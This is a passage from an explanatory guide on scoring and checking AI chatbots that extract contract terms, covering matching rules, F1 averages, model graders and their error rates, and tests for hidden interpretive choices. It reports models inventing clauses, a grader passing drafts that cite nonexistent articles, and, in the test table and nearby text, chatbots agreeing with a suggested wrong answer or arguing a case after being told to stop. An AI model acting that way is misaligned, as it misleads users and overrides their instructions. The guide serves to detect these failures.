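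The full-coverage rule may also explain one of the study's main findings, that models are less correct when they reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode). In this mode, the compressed Qwen3 8B gave fewer wrong "no related clause" answers (12.5%, down from 30.6%). Its Jaccard similarity rose from 0.303 to 0.374, but its F1 fell from 0.475 to 0.187. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model overcomplicates simple tasks. Shorter quotations would produce the same pattern, because trimming a few unneeded words raises Jaccard similarity but fails the full-coverage rule. Reading a few dozen of the answers would show which explanation is right.

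### How absent clauses change F1

F1 doesn't count correct reports that a clause is absent, but it still depends on how many contracts lack the clause. Each of those contracts is another chance for the chatbot to report a clause that isn't there, and each false report lowers precision.

*MExAS* shows the effect with models released since mid-2026. It tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as agents that wrote and ran their own search programs. One of the ten tasks uses clauses from CUAD. When the models received 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, their average F1 was between 92.9% and 94.0%. When they had to search collections of thousands of documents, about 5% of them relevant, Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 64.4%. The researchers conclude that searching a whole collection is much harder than judging single documents.

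Part of that drop occurs because F1 falls as the share of irrelevant documents rises, even if the model judges each document as well as before. Suppose a model recognises 93% of the relevant clauses and wrongly accepts 7% of the others. With equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.93. In a collection of 1,000 clauses with 50 relevant ones, it finds 46 or 47 of the 50 but also accepts about 66 of the other 950, so its F1 is 0.57. But recall fell too, and recall doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant documents. The two GPT models found only 63% to 70% of the relevant documents, partly because they relied on text patterns instead of reading everything. Opus 5.5, which divided the reading among several helper models, found 82%.

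### Onit's test and the average across fields

The other main test of contract extraction is *A Few Good Clauses*, Onit's comparison of its own model, Olava Extract, with five general models on 24 contracts. Lincoln and colleagues report each score as both a micro average and a macro average. The micro average pools the answers for all fields and calculates one score from them. The macro average calculates a score for each field and then takes the mean, so a rare field counts as much as a common one.

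Micro and macro F1 can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot identifies the governing law correctly in each of 20 contracts but misses the source code escrow clause in the two that have one. It has 20 correct answers and two misses, so its micro F1 is 0.95. Its macro F1 is the mean of 1 and 0, which is 0.50. In Tekin's study, the macro F1 over the 41 headings (29.1%) is higher than the micro F1 (14.9%), because a few headings that produced very many wrong passages dominate the pooled count.

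| Model | Precision (micro) | Recall (micro) | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract (Onit) | 0.812 | 0.874 | 0.842 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 0.817 | 0.794 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.693 | 0.898 | 0.783 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.779 | 0.769 |

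Sonnet 4.6 ranks third of the five general models by micro F1 and last by macro F1. GPT-5.4 ranks last by micro F1 but has the highest recall in the table. If missing a term matters more than reporting a false one, F2 is a better summary than F1, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lead the general models on F2 with about 0.85 each. The ranking therefore depends on which error the user wants to avoid, although the F2 scores are all too close to be a reason to prefer GPT-5.4.

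Olava Extract's lead of 0.022 over the best general model comes to roughly seven more correct answers and 18 fewer wrong ones, out of about 550 given. The researchers ran each model once and calculated no confidence intervals, so nobody knows whether the ranking would hold in a second run or on another 24 contracts. The test contracts also came from the same filtered pool of filings as the contracts used to train Olava Extract. Onit, which sells Olava Extract, also chose the fields and the matching rules. The result may still be correct, but a lead this small needs confirmation from researchers with no commercial interest in the outcome.

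Olava Extract leads the best general model by 0.016 in macro F1, and a single field can change a model's average by nearly that much. GPT-5.4 scored 0.475 on payment terms, where the other general models scored between 0.80 and 0.90. If it had matched them, its macro F1 would have been about 0.014 higher.

### Governing law and annual contract value

The scores for single fields are more informative than either average. The five general models scored between 0.923 and 0.977 on governing law, but between 0.250 and 0.476 on annual contract value. An average of 0.8 therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot can fill in a column of contract values.

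Governing law scored higher than the other field even though its matching rule was stricter, so the difference in strictness does not explain the gap. For governing law, the answer had to equal the key exactly. For money, dates and durations, an answer passed if its text matched by containment or if its supporting quotation overlapped with the lawyers' span. Lincoln and colleagues did not convert dates and amounts to a common format before comparing them, so "$120,000 per year" and "USD 120,000.00" are different strings, as are "March 1, 2026" and "1 March 2026".

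Lincoln and colleagues attribute much of the weakness in the currency fields to the lack of normalisation and the need to add amounts up. The lack of normalisation probably doesn't explain all of its assigned share, because an answer in the wrong format could still be marked correct on the strength of its quotation. Few contracts state an annual value in one place. One reader may multiply a monthly fee by twelve, another may add an estimate of usage charges, and a third may conclude that the contract gives no annual value. The lawyers and the models may well have made different choices, so the field needs a better definition. There were also few cases to test. Only a third of the training contracts had an annual value, and if the test contracts are similar, about eight of the 24 did.

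The same rule can be too generous. Read literally, it passes a chatbot that answers "thirty days" and accurately quotes Section 9.1 in support, because the quotation overlaps with the key. That answer should not pass if the value will go into a calendar, so the value and the quotation need separate marks.

A program can easily normalise most values, turning dates into the form 2026-03-01 and amounts into a number with a currency code. The team should write down the doubtful conversions, and the program should leave them for a person to decide. For example, "03/04/2026" is 4 March or 3 April depending on the country, and "two months" is not always sixty days. The key can also list several acceptable forms of an answer.

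### Counting contracts without any error

A buyer's lawyer may care more about how many contracts need no correction than about the share of correct fields. If a chatbot gets each of 26 fields right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 26 right in about 26% of contracts ($0.95^{26} \approx 0.26$).

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, tested recent models on 100 artificial documents from seven fields of business, including law. They asked for specified values, which their scoring program normalised before comparing. GPT-6 Astra had the higher average F1, 96.3% against 93.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 got more documents entirely right, 61 against 59. These figures can't predict how many ordinary contracts a chatbot would get entirely right, because the researchers kept documents that most of the systems failed on in trial runs, which made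 the test much harder than ordinary paperwork. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells one of the tools in the comparison.

The time limit also affected scores. Zhang and colleagues gave each system three hours per document and scored unfinished work as zero. When they rescored the same output with a 30-minute limit, Opus 5.5's average F1 dropped from 93.1% to 75.4%.

In one of their documents, a single mistake can produce hundreds of wrong values. The document contains a report of investment holdings followed by several amendments, and a note near the front explains that a certain type of amendment completely replaces the earlier tables. A system that ignores the last such amendment gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong. One mistake can also affect several fields in a contract. A system that misses Amendment No. 1 gets only the notice period wrong, but if the amendment had changed the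 definition of "Effective Date", every deadline that depends on that date would be wrong. A team that counts fields would record several errors, although correcting one misreading would fix them all. Recording the cause beside each error lets the team count wrong fields and underlying mistakes separately.

### Letting a model apply the rule

A simple program can't apply strict equivalence, because the grader has to recognise that "without cause" and "for convenience" mean the same thing here. A lawyer can, but hiring one to grade thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use a model grader, as Yadav and Gurugubelli did.

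Besides approximate matching, which would accept a wrong number, the German central bank project used a model grader with separate written instructions for each field. The instructions in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* define which financial terms count as equivalent and tell the grader to ignore scanning noise, formatting and singular or plural forms. The grader had to give a reason for each score, and the researchers used these reasons to improve the instructions. A contract team could write similar instructions from the field definitions it gave its lawyers.

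People should then check a sample of the grader's verdicts. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) did so for 100 pairs of answers and key entries from scientific papers. The grader chose between an exact match, too much detail, too little detail and no match. Its verdict matched the human one in 85% of the cases where the people agreed with each other. This figure excludes the cases where they disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

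Errors at that rate can distort a score. Suppose a grader gets 15% of its pass-or-fail verdicts wrong, on good and bad answers alike. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would then score 78% ($0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.78$). A grader may also fail good answers at a different rate than it passes bad ones, so the people checking the grader should report the two rates separately.

### Why scores from different studies don't compare

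The best general model in Onit's test has an F1 of 0.82, and GPT-4.1 has 0.64 in ContractEval. The mix of questions alone could account for most of the difference, because ContractEval has a far larger share with no clause to find. If GPT-4.1 quoted present clauses and reported absent ones at the same rates as in ContractEval, but on Onit's mix of questions, its F1 would be about 0.80. Differences in the matching rule, the fields and the contracts could also affect the scores. Newer models may still be much better than those from a year earlier, but we can't tell from these two scores.

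The contrast is even sharper for the notice needed to stop an automatic renewal. GPT-4.1 mini scored close to zero on this heading in ContractEval, while four of the five general models in Onit's test scored a perfect 1.000 on nearly the same field. Onit tested newer models, but its scoring rules also differ. An answer that gives only the number of days can pass Onit's test but fails ContractEval's full-coverage rule. The samples are also tiny, with 16 contracts containing such a clause in CUAD's test set and probably about six in Onit's.

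Other studies use CUAD in ways that remove part of the task. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only questions that have an answer, so a model loses no points for inventing clauses in contracts that lack them. It also requires the answer to lie within one passage of about 100 words, and it scores answers by token F1.

Scoring methods can also differ in what they count. The old model in Tekin's study returned 30,464 passages, often several overlapping versions of one clause, and 20.3% of them matched the answer key. Its precision was 8.2% by CUAD's official method, because that method counts each labelled span once, however many passages match it. Both figures are correct, but someone planning reviewers' work needs the first, since a person has to look at every passage.

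A comparison of two chatbots is meaningful only if both answer the same questions about the same contracts and one program scores both against the same answer key. Published scores are still useful for choosing which chatbots to compare and for spotting fields, such as annual contract value, where every model does badly.

### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what will happen to the answers.

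| Use of the answer | Matching rule | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer will open the contract at the clause and read it | Any overlap | Recall for each field, and how much surplus text the lawyer has to read |
| The quotation will go into a report | Full coverage, with a limit on surplus text | Precision and recall for each field |
| The value will go into a spreadsheet or calendar | Exact match after normalising | Share of correct values, with the supporting quotation marked separately |
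| Someone will act on a stated right or duty | Strict equivalence | Errors by kind and seriousness |

Accepting any overlap is far too loose for the last two uses. It is reasonable for the first, because a lawyer who opens the contract at Section 9.1 will see the condition that the chatbot left out. Requiring strict equivalence would mark that answer wrong and make the chatbot look worse for this purpose than it is.

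The team should choose the scoring rule before it sees any scores, or it may pick the one that favours the chatbot it already likes. It should also save every answer in full so that it can score the same answers under a second rule with little extra work. If changing the rule reverses the ranking of two chatbots, a lawyer should read the answers that were scored differently and decide which score fits the intended use.

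## Checking answers against the contract without an answer key

Most contracts will never have an answer key, but a manager who asks a chatbot about a supply agreement can check the answer using only the agreement. Lawyers check each other's work in much the same way.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers with up to five years' experience how they review a colleague's answers. One compares each sentence with the relevant part of the contract. The second works out what the answer should include, such as all five exceptions if a clause has five. The third opens every citation, searches the contract for key words in case the answer missed something, then scrolls through the whole document. The fourth also opens the citations and looks at how the contract's clauses and definitions affect each other. None of the four mentioned amendments.

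### Checking one answer

Adding amendments to the lawyers' habits gives a procedure with six steps:

1. Split the answer into single statements, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Search the contract for the exact words of every quotation.
3. Read the passage around each quotation and compare it with the statement.
4. Follow every definition, cross-reference and amendment that affects the passage.
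5. Search the rest of the contract for anything that belongs in the answer but isn't there.
6. Test every "not found".

Suppose someone asks how Customer can leave the invented agreement without giving a reason. The chatbot answers, "Customer may terminate for convenience on sixty days' written notice after the first anniversary of the Effective Date", and quotes Section 9.1 in full. The answer contains five statements:

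| Statement | Section 9.1 alone | With the definitions and Amendment No. 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has the right | True | True |
| Customer needs no reason | True | True |
| The notice period is sixty days | True | False: it is ninety days |
| The notice must be in writing | True | True |
| The right starts after the first anniversary of the Effective Date | True | True, but the reader needs the definition to get the date |

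A search for a whole quoted sentence can fail because of line breaks or curly quotation marks, so it is easier to search for six or eight words and compare the rest by eye. A scanned page may have no searchable text. Searching for a word visible on the page will show whether the text is searchable.

Reading the quoted passage in context guards against accepting a real quotation from the wrong clause. Many contracts set one notice period for ending the contract without a reason and another for ending it after a breach, in nearly the same words. In this example, the quotation comes from the right clause and supports all five statements, so a checker who stopped at the third step would approve the answer.

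It fails at the fourth step. The parties amended Section 9.1 after signing the contract, so the original text doesn't show the change. The checker has to find every later document between the same parties, either by looking through the contract folder or by asking whoever manages the contract, and search each one for the section number and the defined terms in the clause. An amendment that redefined "Effective Date" would change when Customer can leave, even if the amendment didn't mention Section 9.1.

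Chatbots often fail to point out that they lack a document they need. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested this with South Korean fire-safety rules, where one provision often relies on another for a definition. They used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions, such as a rule about floor area and the separate rule on how to measure it. They then withheld the second provision, which made "cannot be determined" the correct choice, and told the models to pick it if the text did not contain the answer. GPT-4o picked it 72% of the time, and four open models did so 43% to 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the checker still needs to know which documents the chatbot received.

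The fifth step matters most for exceptions. If the chatbot gives Supplier's liability cap without the carve-out for confidentiality, every word of the answer may match Section 8.2, and the omission is only apparent if you read to the end of the clause. Other clauses can also contain exceptions, so it helps to search the contract for "liability", "except", "notwithstanding" and "subject to". Omissions can be far more common than false statements. In one set of answers about private contracts, the lawyers working with Enguehard and colleagues marked 24 statements as incorrect and 857 as missing. The answers included only about half of the points the lawyers thought they should.

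When a chatbot answers "not found", there is no quotation to check. If it reports that the agreement has no renewal clause, the checker can search for "renew", "extend" and "successive". But a renewal clause may use none of those words, as in "continues for further periods of one year", so the checker should also read the whole clause on the contract's length and any amendments to it. The invented agreement has no renewal clause, so this answer is correct. With hundreds of contracts, nobody can check every "not found" this way, so the section on human checking explains how to test a sample.

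Checking an answer takes time even when software shows it beside the question. The lawyers in the LeMAJ study spent a little over three minutes per answer on public contracts and about seven on private ones.

### Questions for each kind of statement

Yadav and Gurugubelli wrote a set of challenge questions for AI agents that check extractions. People can also use these questions when comparing a statement with its source. The table lists the main ones in plainer words.

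| The statement gives | What to ask |
|---|---|
| An amount | Does the contract state this figure, or is it merely typical of such clauses? Is the unit right? Is there an "up to" or "at least"? |
| A right or duty | Is the verb "may" or "shall"? What has to happen first? Is there an exception? Does it apply only to certain places, periods or products? |
| A date or period | Does the contract state it, or did the chatbot work it out? Has "thirty days" become "one month"? |
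| A name or governing law | Does it come from the contract or from general knowledge? Is it the full legal name? |

The check in the last row would have caught the expansion of "VS" to "Vendor Services" in Haque and Singh's study. The check in the second row would have caught the more serious error in the same answer, where ChatGPT reversed a condition by dropping "unless".

### How LeMAJ turns the check into a score

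LeMAJ, a method developed at Amazon Web Services and the legal software company Robin AI, uses a language model for this kind of checking. The model receives the contract, the question and the answer, then splits the answer into single statements, called legal data points. It tags a statement "incorrect" if it is false, "irrelevant" if it is true but doesn't help answer the question, and "correct" if it is true and does help. The model then adds any important point that the answer left out and tags it "missing".

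Counting the tags gives three scores:

$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{irrelevant}} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{missing}}$$

The F1 of precision and recall serves as a score for relevance.

In one of the developers' examples, about payment terms, the answer contains three points: payment depends on a schedule in another document, a customer who pays by invoice has 45 days from receiving it, and the order form may specify otherwise. The first two are tagged "correct" and the third "irrelevant". The answer omits a fourth point, tagged "missing", that the supplier may suspend its services if payment is late, unless the payment is in dispute. Correctness is therefore 2/2, or 1.0, and precision, recall and F1 are each 2/3.

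Two of these tags are debatable. The order form can change the 45-day deadline, so a customer who wants to know when to pay would surely find it relevant. Tagging that point "correct" raises F1 to 0.86. The right to suspend services is a consequence of late payment, and some lawyers would expect it under a different heading. Also removing it from the "missing" list raises F1 to 1.0. The same answer can therefore score from 0.67 to 1.0 for relevance, even if every grader reads the contract correctly.

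The correctness score has a different weakness, which is that it counts every statement equally. In the invented agreement, the answer about Customer's right to leave has four true statements and one false one, so its correctness is 0.8. That score suggests the answer is mostly right, but the false statement gives the number that somebody will put in a calendar. If the model grader never received Amendment No. 1, it would score the answer 1.0.

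### Whether lawyers agree more when they check statement by statement

Enguehard and colleagues tested whether splitting answers into statements also helps people. Two legal experts assessed 150 answers about 12 public contracts twice, once by rating each whole answer on a five-point scale and once by tagging the statements LeMAJ had split it into. They agreed on the correctness of 115 answers (77%) when rating whole answers and 132 (88%) when tagging statements. Agreement on relevance rose by one answer, from 53% to 54%.

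The gain on correctness is probably real but may be partly due to the different scales. On a five-point scale, two people can disagree over whether an answer is "completely" or "mostly" correct, whereas with tagging they must either name a false statement or give full marks. Nearly all the answers were also right, so the experts would often have agreed by chance, and the study doesn't report kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement.

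The flat result on relevance matters to anyone planning to build a process on such scores. A written field definition can settle what a question was meant to cover, such as whether "payment terms" includes the consequences of late payment, but splitting the answer doesn't.

### How well LeMAJ's grader matched the lawyers

The developers also compared the grading model's scores with lawyers' scores. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade answers written by an earlier version of the same model, as a precaution against a model scoring its own answers too highly. Both versions are now outdated. For correctness, the correlation between the grader's scores and the lawyers' was 0.70 on the public contracts and 0.26 on the private ones. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Scores based on word overlap with a reference answer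 had a correlation of only about 0.20 with the lawyers' scores, and the correlations for two general-purpose model graders were even lower.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.26 doesn't show that the grader is better at checking answers about public contracts. The public set had so few wrong answers that the developers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong ones to add to the original 150. This gave the grader more errors to detect, and made-up errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

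The correlation between a grader's verdicts and the truth depends partly on what share of the answers are wrong. For a grader that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, the correlation is 0.63 if 12% of the answers are wrong, but only 0.37 if 2% are.

On the private contracts, the grader's correctness score matched the lawyers' 95% of the time after rounding to the nearest quarter point. That is less impressive than it sounds because more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a program that gave every answer full marks would have come close.

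In experiments with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, one version given extra training matched 82% of the lawyers' tags but marked no statements as incorrect, although the lawyers had marked 24. The version with the highest match, 85%, combined three trained models by majority vote and marked only one statement as incorrect. Choosing a grader by overall agreement would therefore have meant choosing one that almost never reports a false statement.

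When the developers examined 212 of LeMAJ's tagging errors, leniency was also the most common fault. In 90 of the errors, the grader had accepted a statement that wasn't detailed enough. In a contract, the missing detail could easily be a condition or an exception.

The developers propose using the grader to decide which answers lawyers can skip. On the public contracts, it cleared 51 of the 150 answers. Lawyers gave the cleared answers an average of 0.96 for correctness, equivalent to two entirely wrong answers among the 51, or more that were partly wrong. The developers report time savings of up to 50% on the private contracts, but that figure is for non-disclosure agreements. Their hours for all nine contract types add up to a saving of about 31%. Even this may be too high, because it assumes that cleared answers take as long to check as the others, and they are probably easier.

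### Measuring a grader's mistakes

A team can measure how often a model grader is wrong before relying on it. People who have the contract mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader marks the same sample. Comparing the two sets of marks gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

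Chae and colleagues made such a comparison for real questions about fire-safety rules. GPT-4o graded its own answers against the official replies from South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers marked the same answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Grader rejects** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

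The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, and nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people accepted. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted (a sensitivity of 61.2/72.0, or 85%) and accepted 3% of those that people rejected (a specificity of 27.1/28.0, or 97%). More than a quarter of its rejections were mistaken. Many of the official replies were short, and the grader tended to penalise answers that gave more detail. Yadav and Gurugubelli's grader, which failed answers for extra conditions, may have made similar mistakes.

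Once a team knows both rates, it can correct the grader's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{Corrected accuracy} = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

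If the fire-safety grader accepted 50% of a new batch of answers, the corrected accuracy would be (0.50 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1), or about 57%.

Uncorrected grading errors can make chatbots look more alike than they are. Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). It would give a chatbot that is right 95% of the time a score of 87%, and one that is right half the time a score of 60%, shrinking a real gap of 45 points to 27.

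The corrected figure needs a margin of error that accounts for both the answers only the grader marked and the ones people also marked. Suppose the 50% pass rate comes from 1,000 answers, and the team measured the grader's accuracy on 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 64%. If people had instead marked a random sample of 200 answers and found 57% of them right, the interval would have been about 50% to 64%, so the grader's 1,000 verdicts add very little here. A grader saves work mainly when a team can measure it once and use it many times, for instance to test twenty versions of a prompt.

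Collecting the wrong answers may be the hardest part. In the private LeMAJ data, fewer than 2% of the statements in the answers were incorrect, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four, far too few to estimate specificity. Because the formula allows right and wrong answers to be gathered separately, a team can add real mistakes saved from earlier tests, which are better for this purpose than invented ones.

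### Using the same correction for another chatbot

The formula gives the right result only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers. Applying the fire-safety rates to Yadav and Gurugubelli's results would lower GPT-5.2's content-error rate from 52% to 45%, but this is only an illustration because the two studies used different graders on different tasks.

A grader's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers, even when the questions are the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this on mathematics and biology exam questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This index is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In mathematics, one grader scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's. In biology, the same grader scored 0.18 and 0.53.

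When Fiedler corrected both models' biology results with rates measured on only one of them, the comparison could favor the wrong model, with a confidence interval that made the result look certain. The danger is greatest for weak graders, because the correction formula divides by the index, and a small index magnifies any mismatch. A team comparing two chatbots should therefore have people mark a sample of answers from each. If the index is low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution, since a different formula won't make up for a poor grader.

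### A grader that passed what examiners failed

GPT-4o, which was too strict as the fire-safety grader, was far too generous in a Polish study. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public purchasing. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a test case. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

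| Draft by | Examiners | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish open model) | 8 | 85 |

The examiners and the grader disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The examiners gave each of the three drafts 0, and the grader gave each 28. Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist. The marks for language and style were much closer, except on Bielik's draft. The examiners admitted that the drafts had looked convincing to them too, until they read the reasoning closely.

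This evidence comes from only three texts, one grader and one prompt, and writing a judgment is much harder than reporting a contract term. In the same study, GPT-4.1 extracted dates, fees and similar details from 101 real cases with an average accuracy of 98%, so a model can be excellent at finding facts and still be poor at legal argument.

The two studies still show that GPT-4o can't be assumed to be a strict or lenient grader in general. It had a reference to compare with in both. One difference is that the fire-safety grader made a single yes-or-no decision about a fairly short answer, while the Polish one awarded points to a long document for broad qualities. Checking contract extractions one statement at a time is closer to the fire-safety task, while rating an entire contract summary for "legal accuracy" is closer to the Polish one.

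Narrow questions seem to help, at least with capable models. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), Korean lawyers and ten models assessed solutions to legal problems issue by issue, recording whether each solution mentioned the issue and whether it reached the right conclusion. The stronger models agreed substantially with the lawyers, but the weaker open models agreed with them only to a limited extent.

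### When several graders agree

Taking the majority verdict of three graders reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the graders share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, found that three model graders agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but did not match the humans' average scores well. The researchers conclude that the graders were following a pattern common to the models.

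Akarajaradwong and Nutanong (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found something similar with answers from the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the same materials. One examiner read the marking rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the range of the two who agreed, and only one came close to the third examiner's marks. Agreement among three leading models was 0.77, compared with 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models' marks alone would not have shown that the rules allowed two readings.

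Contracts can also be ambiguous, for example about whether Customer may send its notice before the first anniversary. A panel of graders could unanimously choose one reading even if the text supports both, so the checker should record both readings and let a lawyer decide.

Graders rank systems more reliably than they measure how good each system is. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, some graders were stricter than others, but swapping one for another did not change how the systems ranked. The Polish grader ranked the systems wrongly, putting Claude's draft ahead of GPT-4.1's, though its three marks were within five points of each other.

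### Having models challenge each other

A model can try to correct answers instead of scoring them. Yadav and Gurugubelli tested this in their second experiment. A small open model, Gemma 4 26B, first searched 120 CUAD contracts for all 41 headings. The same model then played several roles in a debate over each result. A "Skeptic" asked the challenge questions for that type of clause, and a "Supporter" defended the result using only quotations from the contract. If the Skeptic found that the first search had picked the wrong clause, the model repeated the extraction. A "Verifier" then searched the contract independently, and a "Judge" made the final decision.

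The Judge could add a clause only if the Verifier had found it and the debaters agreed, and it could not delete a clause that the Verifier had confirmed.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated clauses | 524 | 287 |
| Content errors | 642 | 641 |
| Share of present clauses missed | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of present clauses found and stated correctly | 41.8% | 43.3% |

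The debate removed 45% of the fabrications without causing more omissions, which is an improvement because a more cautious model would normally miss more clauses. But it barely changed the number of content errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli's explanation is that a model can detect when no text supports a clause, but tends to repeat its own misreadings when it checks. A different model as the Skeptic might do better, but they didn't try one.

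The grading could also explain the result. The grader from their first experiment marked these extractions too. It can fail an extraction for quoting more of a clause than the CUAD label does, and checking against the contract would not prevent that.

It is also unclear how much the debate contributed. The Skeptic and the Supporter ended in agreement 99.94% of the time, and 88% of the debates finished in the first round. Much of the benefit may have come from the Verifier's separate search. If so, a single instruction to look for each reported clause again might achieve nearly as much at lower cost. Yadav and Gurugubelli ran the experiment once and did not compare their method with a simpler second check.

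A team can reasonably use a second pass of this kind to remove clauses that aren't in the contract before a person reviews the results. The reviewer can then focus on comparing the numbers, conditions and exceptions in the remaining clauses with the contract's text, and on checking for amendments.

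## Testing for confident but wrong interpretation

A second search can remove a clause that a chatbot invented, but it helps much less when the contract's wording supports two answers. The chatbot may quote the right clause and confidently state one answer without mentioning the other.

### Where extraction becomes interpretation

As amended, Section 9.1 of the invented agreement lets Customer terminate on ninety days' written notice "after the first anniversary of the Effective Date". Suppose the Effective Date is 1 March 2025. If that phrase limits when Customer may give notice, Customer must wait until after 1 March 2026, and the earliest exit is about 30 May 2026. If it limits when the contract may end, Customer can give notice in early December 2025 and leave just after 1 March 2026, saving about three months' fees.

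Both readings are reasonable. The phrase directly follows "written notice", which favours the later date. But the clause may exist only to guarantee Supplier a year's business, which the earlier date would also do. Judges have rules of thumb for such problems, called canons, including one about which earlier words a phrase like this modifies. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on language about language, describes ongoing work on whether the canons match how people actually write. A canon may therefore strengthen one side's argument without settling the matter.

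Questions about the same agreement can call for quite different work:

| Question | What the answer depends on | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| How many days' notice must Customer give? | The words of Section 9.1 and Amendment No. 1 | Extraction |
| What is the earliest date on which Customer can leave? | A choice between two readings of those words | Interpretation |
| Does an email count as "written notice", if the agreement doesn't define the term? | Whether a general term covers particular facts | Interpretation |
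| Does Customer get prepaid fees back, if the agreement is silent? | Something outside the text, such as a legal default rule | Filling a gap |

The person asking may not notice the change. A column headed "earliest exit date" looks as factual as one headed "notice period", but to fill it in the chatbot has to interpret the clause. A good answer would be something like this:

> The clause can be read two ways. If Customer can give notice only after the first anniversary, the earliest exit is about 30 May 2026. If the contract only has to end after the anniversary, Customer can give notice in early December 2025 and leave just after 1 March 2026.

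This answer gives the reader a reason to ask a lawyer, or to ask Supplier to confirm the date in writing, while "30 May 2026" alone gives none. The shorter answer would also pass most of the checks in the previous section, since the quotation is real, the amendment is included and the arithmetic is right. The field definition should therefore require the chatbot to give every reasonable reading.

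### Five tests for a hidden choice

A team can look for hidden choices by asking about the same point in several ways. Each question should go into a new conversation with the same documents attached, because a chatbot that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

| Test | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The identical question, several times | Some answers give May and others March |
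| Reword | "If Customer wants to leave without a reason, when could the contract first end?" | The date changes although the meaning of the question did not |
| Reverse | "Can Customer leave in March 2026?" and, separately, "Is Customer bound until at least 30 May 2026?" | The chatbot answers "yes" to both |
| Suggest a wrong answer | "The notice period is still sixty days, isn't it?" | The chatbot agrees |
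| Ask for the opposing reading | "What is the strongest argument from the contract's wording for a different date?" | A good argument that the first answer left out |

The suggestion test works on ambiguous points too. A team can ask one copy of the chatbot to confirm the March date and another to confirm the May date. If each confirms the date it was given without mentioning the other, the answer depends on what the user already believed.

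Asking a chatbot for an opposing argument needs a control, because it will usually produce an argument whether or not a good one exists. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an earlier legal study in which most models argued a case even after being told to stop if it had no factual basis. The team should therefore make the same request about a clear point, such as the ninety days. If the chatbot argues just as strongly for sixty, its argument for March is not evidence of ambiguity. A lawyer still has to decide whether the contract's wording supports the argument.

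If a chatbot gives the less common answer one time in ten, a team that asks five times has a 59% chance of never seeing that answer ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Asking twenty times lowers the chance to 12%. Few people will repeat a question twenty times in daily work, but a team can run this test once for each important field before relying on a chatbot.

These tests can reveal a problem, but passing them doesn't prove that an answer is right. A chatbot that gives 30 May in all twenty runs has chosen the same interpretation each time without saying so. The team can detect this only by comparing the answer with one a lawyer wrote beforehand.

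### Asking the same question twenty times

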